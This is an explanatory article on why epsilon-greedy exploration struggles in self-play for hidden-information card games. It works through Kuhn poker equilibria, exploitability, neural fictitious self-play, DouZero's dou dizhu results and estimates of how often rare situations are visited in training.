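# Epsilon-greedy exploration in self-play for games with hidden information: how it fails and what can replace it

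## Hidden information, self-play and the need to explore

Self-play trains a program to play a game by having it play against copies or earlier versions of itself and change its play according to who won and by how much. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program learned this way, and self-play later produced programs that beat the best humans at Go and chess. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and collecting rewards instead of copying worked examples. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers its use in board games, poker and video games.

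A self-play learner has to explore, which means sometimes trying a move it does not yet rate as best. If it only repeats the moves it already prefers, it gathers no evidence about the others and can settle on a poor strategy that a few experiments would have corrected. The simplest rule for exploring, epsilon-greedy, replaces a small fixed share of the learner's moves with random ones. This rule works less well in games with hidden information. In poker, for example, a good player has to stay unpredictable even after it has finished learning, and how often it bets with one card changes the value of betting with another.

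### A poker game with three cards

In 1950, Harold Kuhn published a poker game small enough to work out by hand. The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot (the ante) and get one card face down, and the third card stays hidden. Player 1 moves first and may check (pass) or bet one more chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 either calls, matching the chip, or folds, giving up the pot. If player 1 checks, player 2 may also check or may bet one chip, and player 1 must then call or fold that bet. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins the pot. The loser of a hand loses two chips if a bet was called and one chip otherwise.

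A bet with the jack is a bluff. The jack loses every showdown, so the bet pays only when the other player folds.

Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker holds the queen, has checked, and now faces a bet. Player 2 has either the jack or the king, and player 1 cannot tell which. These two positions form a single information state, which is everything one player knows at a decision point and covers all the positions that player cannot tell apart. Kuhn poker has twelve information states, six per player, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, puts the number at about 3 × 10^14 for limit Texas hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes, and about 6 × 10^161 for the no-limit version used in computer poker competitions. No learner will visit more than a tiny fraction of those, which is one reason it matters how a learner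 chooses what to try.

A policy assigns a probability to each legal action at each information state. Because they depend on the information state and not on the true position, player 1 must use the same probabilities when holding a queen, whether the opponent has a jack or a king.

The reach probability of a point in the game is the chance that play arrives there, which is the product of the probabilities of all the moves and deals on the way. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) splits it into one factor for each player's moves and one for chance. In the queen example, the dealer gives player 1 the queen and player 2 the jack one time in six. If player 1 always checks a queen and player 2 bluffs with a jack one time in three, the probability of reaching the bet with these cards is 1/6 × 1 × 1/3, or 1/18. If player 2 holds the king instead and always bets it, the probability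 is 1/6 × 1 × 1, or 1/6.

Comparing the two numbers gives player 1's belief, the probabilities it assigns to the hidden facts, which are one quarter for the jack and three quarters for the king. Player 1's own factor is the same in both products and cancels out, so the belief depends only on the deal and on how player 2 plays. Player 1's own moves do affect how often it reaches this information state, so a learner that rarely makes the moves leading there gets little training in what to do there.

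### Beating a player who never bluffs

A best response is the policy that earns the most against a fixed opponent policy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. At equilibrium in Kuhn poker, player 1 loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average because it has to act first. Player 2 has only one equilibrium policy. With the king, it always bets or calls. With the queen, it checks when it can and calls a bet one time in three. With the jack, it folds to any bet and bluffs one time in three after a check.

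If player 2 never bluffs and everything else stays the same, player 1 can work out its best response card by card. The average winnings, in chips, are as follows.

| Player 1's card | Against equilibrium play | Against a player 2 who never bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | −1/3 | 0 |
| King | 7/6 | 7/6 |
| Average over deals | −1/18 | 1/18 |

The difference comes entirely from hands where player 1 holds the queen. Once player 2 stops bluffing, a bet after a check can only mean the king, so player 1 folds and loses just the ante. When player 2 has the jack, it checks, and player 1 wins the ante without having to guess. Player 2 goes from winning an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand to losing 1/18.

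Player 1 has more freedom. In equilibrium it can bluff at any rate from 0 to 1/3, but it must bet the king at three times that rate. A player 1 who never bluffs is therefore safe only if it also checks every king.

Exploitability turns this kind of weakness into one number for a pair of policies. Write J(π₁, π₂) for player 1's average winnings when player 1 uses policy π₁ and player 2 uses π₂. Then, as Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it:

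exploitability(π₁, π₂) = ½ × [ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ]

The first term is what a best-responding player 1 earns against π₂. The second is what a best-responding player 2 allows π₁ to earn. Half the difference is the average profit of a worst-case opponent who spends half the hands in each seat. Pair an equilibrium player 1 with the player 2 who never bluffs and the formula gives ½ × [1/18 − (−1/18)], which is 1/18 of a chip per hand. At an equilibrium the two terms are equal and exploitability is zero. (For large games the best responses are themselves hard to compute, and researchers often have to approximate them.)

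The number is most meaningful in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, a player who follows an equilibrium policy and plays both seats equally often cannot lose on average against any opponent. Schmid uses a driving example to show that this guarantee need not hold in other games. Two drivers meet at a crossroads. "You stop and I go" is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse, but if each driver follows the equilibrium in which they go, they crash.

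### Why good play needs randomness

The bluffing rate of one in three follows from player 1's choice when holding the queen. Suppose player 2 always bets a king after a check, and bets a jack with probability b. Player 1 can't see player 2's card, so the value of calling a bet depends on b. The odds of jack to king are b to 1. A call wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, which averages 2(b − 1)/(b + 1). A fold loses one chip. Calling and folding have equal value when b = 1/3.

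If player 2 bluffs less than that, player 1 should fold every queen, and player 2 stops winning a second chip with its kings. If player 2 bluffs more, player 1 should call with every queen, and player 2 loses two chips too often with its jacks. So what player 2 earns by betting a king depends on how often it would have bet if it held a jack instead.

At the equilibrium, betting and checking with the jack are both worth minus one chip to player 2, so a learner can't tell from these values that it should bet one time in three. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner takes two points instead of one whenever either player throws scissors. The best policy there is rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent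 playing that way, all three throws are worth zero, so a program that looks one move ahead can't recover the proportions. If it breaks the tie by always throwing rock, an opponent who notices will throw paper.

In chess, both players see the whole board, so a position has the same value however the players reached it. A perfect player could therefore always play the same move in a given position without any disadvantage.

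Schmid traces the contrast to how a best response works. When nothing is hidden, a player only needs to consider how the opponent will act from now on. With hidden information, the player also needs to know how the opponent acted earlier, because that determines which hidden cards are likely now. He also shows that the number of actions an optimal policy may have to mix is tied to how many states the opponent might be in. When there is only one such state, as in chess, one action is enough.

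### Epsilon-greedy and the two jobs of randomness

The greedy action is the action the learner currently estimates to be best. Epsilon-greedy takes a uniformly random legal action with probability epsilon, a number between 0 and 1, and otherwise takes the greedy action. The random draw can land on the greedy action too. With |A| legal actions, the exact probabilities, which Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also gives, are therefore:

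- greedy action: 1 − epsilon + epsilon/|A|
- every other legal action: epsilon/|A|

With two actions and epsilon at 0.1, epsilon-greedy picks the higher-rated action 95% of the time and the other 5%, no matter how far apart the estimates are. In an example from Murphy (2024), *Reinforcement Learning*, a learner that rates its two actions 4.9 and 5.1 behaves exactly like one that rates them 1 and 9.

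Kuhn poker shows why a learner needs epsilon-greedy exploration. Suppose a learner in player 2's seat bluffs once with the jack against a king and loses two chips. Its estimate for betting is now −2, while its estimate for checking is −1, because checking with a jack always loses the ante. A purely greedy learner would never bluff again, so it would never discover that queens sometimes fold. With epsilon at 0.1, an epsilon-greedy learner still bluffs one time in twenty, so its estimate for betting can recover.

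That one-in-twenty bluff is exploration noise, randomness for trying things out during training. Its exact proportions are chosen for convenience, and the finished player is better off without it. The equilibrium's one-in-three bluff is strategic randomness, which keeps the finished player unpredictable. It belongs in the final policy, and its proportions, which differ between information states, have to be right.

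With epsilon at 2/3, player 2 bluffs with the jack one time in three, as long as checking is its greedy action, but it also folds the king to a bet one time in three, which gives up a certain win. If the designer instead switches epsilon off when training ends, the remaining greedy policy either always bluffs or never does. Learners that use epsilon-greedy in such games therefore need another source of strategic randomness. One example is the record of the learner's own average play in neural fictitious self-play, the method of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016).

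### Learning values and learning policies

Epsilon-greedy needs estimates to be greedy about, and value learning supplies them. The learner keeps a number Q(s, a) for each information state s and action a, its estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes a at s. The Monte Carlo way of improving the estimate is to play the hand to the end, note the return G (the chips won or lost), and move the estimate a little toward it:

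Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ G − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is a small step size. Q-learning does not wait for the end of the hand. It uses the reward r received so far plus the learner's own best estimate at its next decision point s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

If the hand is over, the max term drops out and only the payoff remains. Because of that max, Q-learning estimates what the greedy policy would earn from s′ onward, even when the learner is making random moves. A plain Monte Carlo return, by contrast, includes whatever the learner loses through random moves later in the hand. As *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out, Q-learning is guaranteed to reach optimal play if, among other conditions, the learner keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. Purely greedy play can break that condition from the first hand if the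 starting estimates happen to keep it away from some actions or states. The guarantee also assumes a fixed environment. In self-play the opponent is part of the environment and keeps changing, so an estimate of what a bluff earns can become outdated while the learner is still refining it.

Policy-gradient learning has no greedy step. The learner adjusts the policy directly, usually as a neural network that takes an information state and outputs a probability for each action. It plays by sampling from those probabilities. After each batch of games, it raises the probability of actions that did better than expected and lowers that of actions that did worse, with larger changes for larger differences. Such a policy can bluff one time in three, which a plain greedy policy cannot, and Rudolph and colleagues count this among the differences between the two families. They also warn that in self-play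 its probabilities often circle around an equilibrium or drift away from it instead of settling there. Exploration comes from the same sampling, with no separate epsilon. If the network's probability for betting a jack falls close to zero, the learner almost stops bluffing and loses nearly all the evidence that could raise the probability again.

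## Running epsilon-greedy self-play step by step

Epsilon-greedy self-play repeats the same loop millions of times. Large systems usually split the work between actors, which are processes that play games, and a learner, which updates the network. One round works as follows.

1. Each actor copies the current Q-network from the learner.
2. The actor deals a game and plays every seat. At each decision it computes Q(s, a) for all legal actions at the information state of the player to move. It then chooses by the epsilon-greedy rule.
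3. When the game ends, the actor stores each decision together with the rewards that followed it.
4. The learner works out a target value for each stored decision and moves the network's estimate toward it.
5. The actors copy the updated network and deal again.

The designer still has to choose the target, the size of epsilon and how it varies, which players explore, and what happens to the noise when training ends.

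### The learning target

The target in step 4 can be the Monte Carlo return or the Q-learning target. Researchers call the Q-learning target bootstrapped because it uses the network's own estimates at the next decision.

The Monte Carlo return includes any losses caused by the player's own later random moves, and how often those moves occur depends on epsilon. In a game with thirty decisions, the chance of at least one randomly chosen move is 26% when epsilon is 0.01 (1 − 0.99³⁰) and 96% when epsilon is 0.1.

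The maximum in the bootstrapped target screens out those random moves. The other players' random moves stay in, as Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out. (Their learners played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which you see everyone's cards except your own.)

Taking a maximum also biases the estimates upward. Suppose ten actions are all worth zero, and the network estimates their values with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.15 on average. With a hundred actions it will be about 0.25. The learner then carries that error into its estimate for the previous move, where it takes another maximum.

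Bootstrapping is also slow in card games, which usually give a reward only at the end, so the result passes back through the estimates one decision at a time. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) uses a compromise that adds up the actual rewards over several moves before applying the maximum. This speeds up learning but lets some of the player's own random moves back into the target.

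### How much noise, and whose

A larger epsilon produces more data on rarely chosen actions, but it also makes the training games less like the ones the trained player will face. A player who makes ten decisions in a game finishes it without drawing any action at random 35% of the time when epsilon is 0.1, and 90% of the time when it is 0.01.

Many designers shrink epsilon as training goes on. The poker learner in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, by Johannes Heinrich and David Silver, started epsilon at 0.06 in one experiment and shrank it with the inverse square root of the number of iterations, so training for a hundred times as many iterations cuts it to a tenth. Shrinking epsilon lets the learner make its final refinements against opponents who rarely blunder. But in self-play, if the opponents change their habits late in training, a bad action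 may become good when the learner hardly ever tries it anymore.

Horgan and colleagues spread epsilon over the actors instead of over time. Their system, Ape-X, learned Atari video games with 360 actors. Actor i out of N, counting from zero, keeps the same value for the whole of training:

epsilon_i = epsilon^(1 + i × alpha/(N − 1))

With eight actors and alpha at 7, the exponent goes up by one from each actor to the next.

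| Actor i | Exponent | Base epsilon 0.1 | Base epsilon 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.001 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.026 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.00000001 | 0.00066 |

Ape-X used a base of 0.4, so even the actor with the lowest epsilon drew a random move about once in 1,500 decisions. Hu and Foerster used 0.1 for Hanabi, with 80 actor threads. With these settings, 68 of the 80 threads explore less than once in a hundred moves, and the average epsilon is about 0.7%. The threads with the lowest epsilon are effectively greedy.

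Horgan and colleagues wanted both low-epsilon actors, which get further into the game, and high-epsilon actors, which keep the data from becoming too specialised. Atari has no opponent who is also learning, though. In self-play, the shared memory mixes games against low-epsilon and high-epsilon opponents, so the network's estimate of a bluff's value averages over opponents who fold by accident at very different rates.

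Hu and Foerster gave all players in a game the same epsilon for simplicity. Alternatively, one player per game can explore while the others play greedily, as they will after training. Other players' random moves then don't affect the explorer's returns, but a two-player game needs twice as many deals to produce the same number of random moves.

Researchers usually set epsilon to zero after training, as Hu and Foerster did. That makes sense in Hanabi, where players cooperate and have no reason to be unpredictable, and where random moves make it harder for teammates to draw inferences from each other's play. In a game that calls for bluffing, it produces a player that always makes the same move in the same situation.

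### An epsilon-greedy player at rock-paper-scissors

Take ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with one point to the winner, and suppose that the learner's greedy action is rock. An opponent who always throws paper wins a point whenever the greedy action comes up, which happens with probability 1 − epsilon. The rest of the time the learner throws at random, and against a random throw paper wins, ties and loses equally often. The opponent's average is therefore

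(1 − epsilon) × 1 + epsilon × 0 = 1 − epsilon

With epsilon at 0.1 the exploitability is 0.9, when the worst possible score is 1. Switching the noise off makes it exactly 1.

Raising epsilon makes the player less exploitable here only because uniformly random play is an equilibrium strategy in this game. In the double-scissors version from Brown and colleagues, where the best mix is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, no combination of greedy action and epsilon gets the exploitability below 0.2 points. For example, if rock is the greedy action and epsilon is 0.6, the player throws rock 60% of the time, and an opponent can win 0.2 points a game with either rock or paper.

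Fan and Farina (2026) point out in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with no opponent acts randomly mostly to explore, and does so less as it improves, while a learner in a game with hidden information has to keep much of its randomness.

### Why the learners chase each other

Two epsilon-greedy learners won't keep playing rock and paper against each other for long. Suppose player 2's greedy action is rock and epsilon is 0.1. Player 1's correct estimates are 0.9 for paper, 0 for rock and −0.9 for scissors, so its greedy action is paper. Player 2 keeps losing with rock, so its estimate for rock falls until scissors becomes its greedy action.

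Paper is now worth −0.9 to player 1 and rock is worth 0.9, but player 1 still has the old estimates. With a step size of 0.01, it needs about 69 more throws of paper before the estimate for paper falls from 0.9 to 0. That takes about 74 games, in which random exploration produces only two or three throws of rock. So player 1 abandons paper because paper has been losing, having learned almost nothing about how good rock has become. Once it switches to rock, its estimate for rock climbs quickly, player 2 starts losing with scissors, and the cycle continues with the next throw.

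Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, worked out where the players' strategies end up as each adapts to the other in games with two players and two actions each. They studied an idealised learner that takes infinitely small steps, which turns the update rule into differential equations. With epsilon at 0.1, the greedy action gets nineteen times as many updates as the other. The equations change abruptly whenever either player's greedy action changes.

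In *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning*, Gomes and Kowalczyk (2009) modelled epsilon-greedy learners and contrasted them with learners that use Boltzmann exploration, where the chance of choosing an action rises smoothly with its estimated value.

One of the games Wunder and colleagues studied is matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. They found that the learners' strategies cycle, but the cycles shrink. In each cycle, the random moves bring the estimates for heads and tails slightly closer together, and in the long run the players approach the equilibrium of playing each side half the time.

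They count the learner as converged if how often it uses each action, measured over a short stretch of play, holds steady. But at any moment it still has a single greedy action and plays it 95% of the time. If the designer stops training and saves the network, the result is one point on the circle, and an opponent who finds out which point wins an average of 0.9 per game at a stake of 1.

In some games, the learners never settle, even in this loose sense. Wunder and colleagues proved this for games that have a single equilibrium in which both players mix and some other outcome that pays both of them more. In their example, a parent can spoil or punish and a child can behave or misbehave. Spoiling a well-behaved child pays both sides more than the equilibrium does, so their estimates rise toward those payoffs. Then the child finds that misbehaving pays even better, the parent turns to punishing,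 and the cycle repeats.

No zero-sum game has an outcome like that, since one side's gain is the other's loss. Two-action zero-sum games with a mixed equilibrium therefore belong to the favorable class. But the proofs assume tiny steps and two actions, so they don't extend to rock-paper-scissors, let alone to a neural network learning poker.

### Neural fictitious self-play

If a learner's history contains actions in the right proportions, one fix is to keep that history. The idea goes back to fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951. Each player repeatedly plays a best response to the average of everything its opponent has done so far. The best responses may never settle, but in two-player zero-sum games the averages converge to a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose history is equal parts rock, paper and scissors has an unexploitable average policy, even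 if its play at each stage was predictable.

Heinrich and Silver built a neural version of this in 2016. Every player has two networks and two memories.

- The first network estimates Q-values. It learns by Q-learning from a memory of recent moves and rewards, and its epsilon-greedy policy serves as an approximate best response.
- The second network holds the average policy. It learns to imitate the player's own past best-response moves, which sit in a separate memory. That memory uses reservoir sampling, a way of discarding old entries so that what remains is a uniform sample of the whole history.

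At the start of each game, each player chooses its epsilon-greedy best response with probability 0.1 or its average policy with probability 0.9, and plays it for the whole game. Both players are therefore epsilon-greedy in only 1% of games. Heinrich and Silver call the 0.1 the anticipatory parameter. If it were zero, the players would always use their average policies and generate no best-response moves to imitate. Because it is small, each player trains its Q-network against opponents who mostly play their average policies, as fictitious play requires.

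Training a network to imitate the stored moves also averages past policies correctly, without anyone computing reach probabilities. Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker has used two policies for equally many hands. Policy A bets the queen nine times in ten, and folds to a bet when it has checked. Policy B always checks the queen and always calls a bet. Policy A has to decide whether to call only a tenth as often as policy B, so the history contains ten calls for every fold. The policy that reproduces the mixture therefore calls 10 times out of 11, whereas a simple average of the two policies would call half the time.

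In the published algorithm, a player using its best response stores every move it makes, including the random ones, so the average policy also learns to imitate the exploration noise. With three legal actions and epsilon held at 0.06, about 2% of the stored moves at any information state would be random folds, even when the player holds an unbeatable hand.

Shrinking epsilon helps only partly, because the reservoir used for imitation still holds early, noisy moves. If epsilon falls with the inverse square root of training time, its average over the whole history is about twice its current value. A designer can avoid this problem by storing the greedy action in the reservoir even when the player made a random move.

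### The Leduc experiment of 2016

Heinrich and Silver tested the method on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards (three ranks, two of each) and two betting rounds. It has 936 information states by Fan and Farina's count, compared with twelve in Kuhn poker. Epsilon started at 0.06 and decayed toward zero. Neural fictitious self-play reached an exploitability of 0.06. Exact fictitious play, which uses lookup tables and goes through the entire game on every pass, typically takes about 1,000 passes to reach that level. Larger networks did better.

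They then tested changes to the method. Learning diverged when the imitation memory kept only recent moves instead of a sample of the whole history, and progress stalled when they raised the anticipatory parameter to 0.5.

For comparison, they ran DQN (deep Q-learning), which combines Q-learning with a neural network and a replay memory and had recently reached human-level scores on many Atari games. DQN's greedy policy was bound to be exploitable because it never randomizes. To make the comparison fair, they added a second network that learned DQN's average policy from its play without influencing its moves. They tried all twelve combinations of three learning rates, two starting values of epsilon and two kinds of memory, and kept the best. The greedy policy was highly exploitable, and the average policy didn't approach an equilibrium either.

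The failure of DQN's average policy is the more interesting result, because DQN also learns a best response to a record of past opponents. Heinrich and Silver attribute this failure to the data. DQN players generate all their games with their current epsilon-greedy policies, so successive games are similar and cover only a narrow set of states. In neural fictitious self-play, most moves come from an average policy that changes more and more slowly, so the networks learn from data that shift gradually.

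This explanation is plausible, but Heinrich and Silver didn't test it separately. It fits the stall at 0.5, where players use their epsilon-greedy policies half the time, though Heinrich and Silver attribute the stall to a known stability condition of fictitious play.

An appendix reports a test of whether noise in the best response could make the method fail. The test uses the exact, table-based version, which computes best responses by working backward from the end of the game. At each step, with probability epsilon, the program passes back the value of a random action instead of the best one. More noise consistently gave worse results, but the policies stayed stable and kept improving at every noise level. This suggests that the method can tolerate imprecise best responses. The test doesn't show what happens when the learner never reaches some situations, because the exact version visits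 all of them.

Neural fictitious self-play was the first deep reinforcement learning method to come close to equilibrium through self-play in a game with hidden information. It is no longer among the best methods, and it did worse than ordinary policy-gradient methods in the 2025 comparison by Rudolph and colleagues.

### DouZero

The best-known success of epsilon-greedy play under hidden information came in 2021, in the Chinese card game dou dizhu ("fight the landlord"), and used no average policy. The landlord gets 20 cards and plays alone against two peasants with 17 each, and the side that first empties a hand wins. Players put down pairs, triples, runs and other combinations, of which there are 27,472. Earlier DQN agents had won under 20% of games against simple rule-based programs after twenty days of training.

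*DouZero* (Zha, Xie and colleagues, 2021) used the plain loop from the start of this section with Monte Carlo returns. Epsilon stayed at 0.01 for all three players. Each player had a separate Q-network, and training ran for 30 days with 45 actors on a single server with four graphics cards.

They had three reasons for avoiding the bootstrapped maximum. First, the overestimation described above gets worse as the number of actions grows, and in their trials DQN often diverged. Second, dou dizhu games are long and give a reward only at the end, which slows bootstrapping. Third, computing the maximum requires running a large network on every legal move at every update. Monte Carlo returns are noisy, but the learner can average out the noise over parallel games, which take little compute to run.

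The number of legal moves also limits how much epsilon-greedy can explore. One example hand has 391 legal moves, so with epsilon at 0.01 the program tries any particular non-greedy move about once in 39,000 visits, and it will almost never see the same information state twice. DouZero gets around this by feeding each move into the network as a grid of cards, so if three kings with a spare three turn out well, the network's estimate for three jacks with a spare three also rises. Most of what the program learns about untried moves comes from this kind of generalisation.

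Zha and colleagues trained one version to maximise wins and another to maximise points. The results below come from 10,000 deals, each played twice with the sides swapped.

| Opponent | DouZero's wins | Points per game |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaDou (2019, self-play with search) | 58.6% | 0.258 |
| Network trained on 226,230 expert human matches | 65.9% | 0.700 |
| CQN (deep Q-learning on pre-sorted combinations) | 81.0% | 1.685 |
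| Random legal moves | 98.9% | 3.036 |

In October 2020, DouZero ranked first of 344 programs on Botzone, an online platform for game-playing bots. Within ten days of training, it surpassed DeltaDou, which had taken two months to train.

Zha and colleagues also tried two variations, each in a single run. Replacing the full return with SARSA's bootstrapped target, which uses the action the player takes next, made learning slightly slower. An actor-critic version, which trains a policy alongside the Q-network, failed. The main experiments kept epsilon at 0.01, so we can't tell from them how much of DouZero's strength came from the way it explored.

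### What happened to DouZero's record

*DouZero+* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports that DouZero had fallen to about twentieth on Botzone by 2022, and that most of the programs above it were hand-written and rule-based. Botzone rankings fluctuate a lot because each bot plays fewer than ten rated games a day.

DouZero+ kept the same learning method and added two networks. One predicts the next player's cards. The other discards lopsided deals before play begins, so the actors spend their time on games that either side could win. Discarding these deals helped more than predicting cards. DouZero+ stayed in the top five and held first place for several months.

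Policy-gradient programs later beat DouZero. Fan and Farina played 100,000 deals per pairing, each with the sides swapped. DouZero lost by 0.141 per game to PerfectDou, a 2022 program, and by 0.286 to Fan and Farina's own method, VRPO, which had trained on only about a quarter as many moves. Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), has also beaten DouZero. These programs differ from DouZero in many ways, so the margins can't be attributed to exploration alone. PerfectDou and VRPO, for instance, train with a value network that is given all the cards.

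It is less clear how well DouZero plays against people. In *AlphaDou*, Lei and Lei (2024) describe it as still well below human experts, partly because it trained without the bidding that decides who becomes landlord. But DouZero beat DeltaDou, which reportedly played about as well as top humans. AlphaDou is a modified version of DouZero's method that includes bidding.

### Why greedy play may cost little at dou dizhu

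DouZero's finished policy picks the move with the highest estimate, so it always plays the same move in a given information state. That would be a serious weakness in Kuhn poker, but it may matter less in DouDizhu for a few reasons.

The first is the size of the hands. In Kuhn poker with three jacks of different suits instead of one, player 2 could always bluff with the jack of spades and never with the other two. The opponent can't see the suit, so it faces the same one-in-three bluffing rate as before, without player 2 randomizing its bluffs. Sokota and colleagues put the number of possible deals in dou dizhu above 3 × 10²⁴. A fixed rule that depends on every card in the hand can look quite unpredictable to an opponent. This makes good deterministic play possible, but nothing in particular leads a learner that only compares values to bluff with the right share of its hands.

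The peasants are also partners who can't see each other's cards. Each benefits if the other can read its moves, so both have a reason to play predictably.

Hidden cards may also matter less to the landlord than to the peasants. Before building their card-guessing network, Zhao and colleagues ran a version of DouZero that could see the next player's hand. The peasants improved clearly, but the landlord improved only somewhat. The researchers suggest that a landlord with weak cards can't do much even when it knows the next player's hand. The less a player's best move depends on hidden cards, the more the game resembles one with no hidden information, such as chess.

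Finally, the tests so far are easy on a predictable player, because bots that don't adapt never exploit its habits. In limit Texas hold'em, for example, Heinrich and Silver compared their average policy with a version that always took the average policy's most likely action. Against a strong fixed program called SmooCT, the average policy lost about 50 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, while the deterministic version lost only about 20. An opponent who studied the deterministic version for a few thousand hands might have done much better against it. In dou dizhu, nobody knows how much such an opponent could win. Zha and colleagues consider exploitability impossible to compute there because the game has three players and so many states.

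## Computing which situations will be missed

Before training starts, a designer can estimate how often epsilon-greedy play will reach a given situation. The estimate comes from counting deviations, the moves on the way there that differ from the learner's greedy action. Epsilon-greedy makes any particular deviation with probability epsilon/|A|. For a situation k deviations away:

expected visits = games played × chance of the deal × (epsilon/|A|)^k

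With epsilon at 0.06 and three legal actions, the player has a 2% chance of taking each non-greedy action. The table shows the expected number of visits in 10 million games to a situation that can arise with any cards.

| Deviations k | Chance per game | Expected visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 0.000008 | 80 |
| 4 | 0.00000016 | 1.6 |

The counts fall further if the situation also requires a particular hand. A Texas hold'em player gets a pair of aces once in 221 hands, so a situation that requires aces and two deviations comes up about 18 times, and one that requires aces and three deviations probably never comes up. The formula also leaves out the probability of the greedy moves that lead to the situation, which is 96% per move here. Ten such moves reduce the count by a third.

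The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a variant that draws the random move only from the non-greedy actions. Each deviation then has a 3% chance, and the four-deviation situation gets 8 visits instead of 1.6. Two programs with the same stated epsilon can therefore have quite different coverage.

Raising epsilon helps the rarest situations most, because visits to a situation that requires k deviations grow with the kth power of epsilon. At 0.3, the four-deviation situation gets 1,000 visits, but a player who makes ten decisions per game then completes only 3% of games without choosing at random. Giving each actor a different epsilon, as Ape-X does, has a similar effect. In the eight-actor example with a base of 0.4, the actor with the highest epsilon supplies 97% of the visits to a four-deviation situation, so almost all the learner's data on that situation comes from games where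 every player chooses at random 40% of the time.

A few visits are not enough to learn from. Suppose the payoff after some move has a standard deviation of 5 chips, and the move is better than the alternative by half a chip on average. The learner needs about 400 tries to measure the average payoff to within a quarter of a chip. If each try requires three exploratory deviations, collecting them takes 50 million games.

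The counts are also averages, so a situation with 1.6 expected visits has a one in five chance of getting none. A game with a thousand such situations will leave about 200 unseen. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) uses a measure called covering length, which is the number of games the learner needs to have a one in two chance of having tried every action in every state. Covering length is at least proportional to one over the probability of the rarest combination of state and action.

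To count deviations, the designer needs an approximate greedy policy, such as a rule-based bot or a network from a short trial run. The resulting visit estimates are often too low, for two reasons. The greedy policy changes during training, so a move that is now a deviation may have been the greedy choice for a while. Neural networks such as DouZero's also generalize across similar situations, so if a network treats a hundred situations alike, a visit to one trains it on the others.

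### Decay, two explorers and neural fictitious self-play

Shrinking epsilon during training reduces visits to distant situations far more than visits to near ones. If epsilon falls linearly from 0.06 to zero, visits drop by a factor of k + 1. The inverse-square-root schedule that Heinrich and Silver used reduces visits even more. The last column below assumes that epsilon falls from 0.06 to 0.0006 over training, decreasing after every 1,000 games.

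| Deviations k | Constant epsilon | Straight-line decay | Inverse-square-root decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 1,300 | 4 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.0003 |

Under the last schedule, more than half of the double deviations happen in the first 1% of training, when the opponents are weakest.

The count k includes every player's deviations. If a situation arises only after an opponent makes an unusual raise, and the right reply is a move the learner currently rates second, learning that reply takes two deviations, one from each player. When only one player explores per game, the two deviations never occur together.

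In neural fictitious self-play, each player uses its epsilon-greedy policy in only a tenth of its games. If one player has to make all the deviations, visit counts fall by a factor of ten. If both have to deviate, they fall by a factor of a hundred, so 4,000 visits become 40. In Heinrich and Silver's published algorithm, the average policy also imitates random moves, which makes up for part of this loss. Storing only greedy moves removes that extra exploration.

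### Rare but decisive situations

Most of the situations that training misses don't matter. Current play seldom reaches the ones that do, but the policy's choices there have a large effect on its payoff or its exploitability.

A missed situation is dangerous when its reach probability is low because of the opponent's factor, which an opponent can change at will. A situation that is rare because of the deal stays rare against any opponent. Suppose the learner's reply to some strange raise is a mistake that loses 2 chips, and its training opponents make the raise once in a million games. In training, the mistake loses two millionths of a chip per game. But an opponent looking for the mistake can make the raise whenever possible, which brings its own factor up to 1. If the cards and the learner's own moves allow the raise one hand in ten, the learner loses 0.2 chips per hand.

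A policy can also miss a profitable line of play that it could reach only by deviating several times from its current strategy. It then wins less than it could, even though no opponent is exploiting it.

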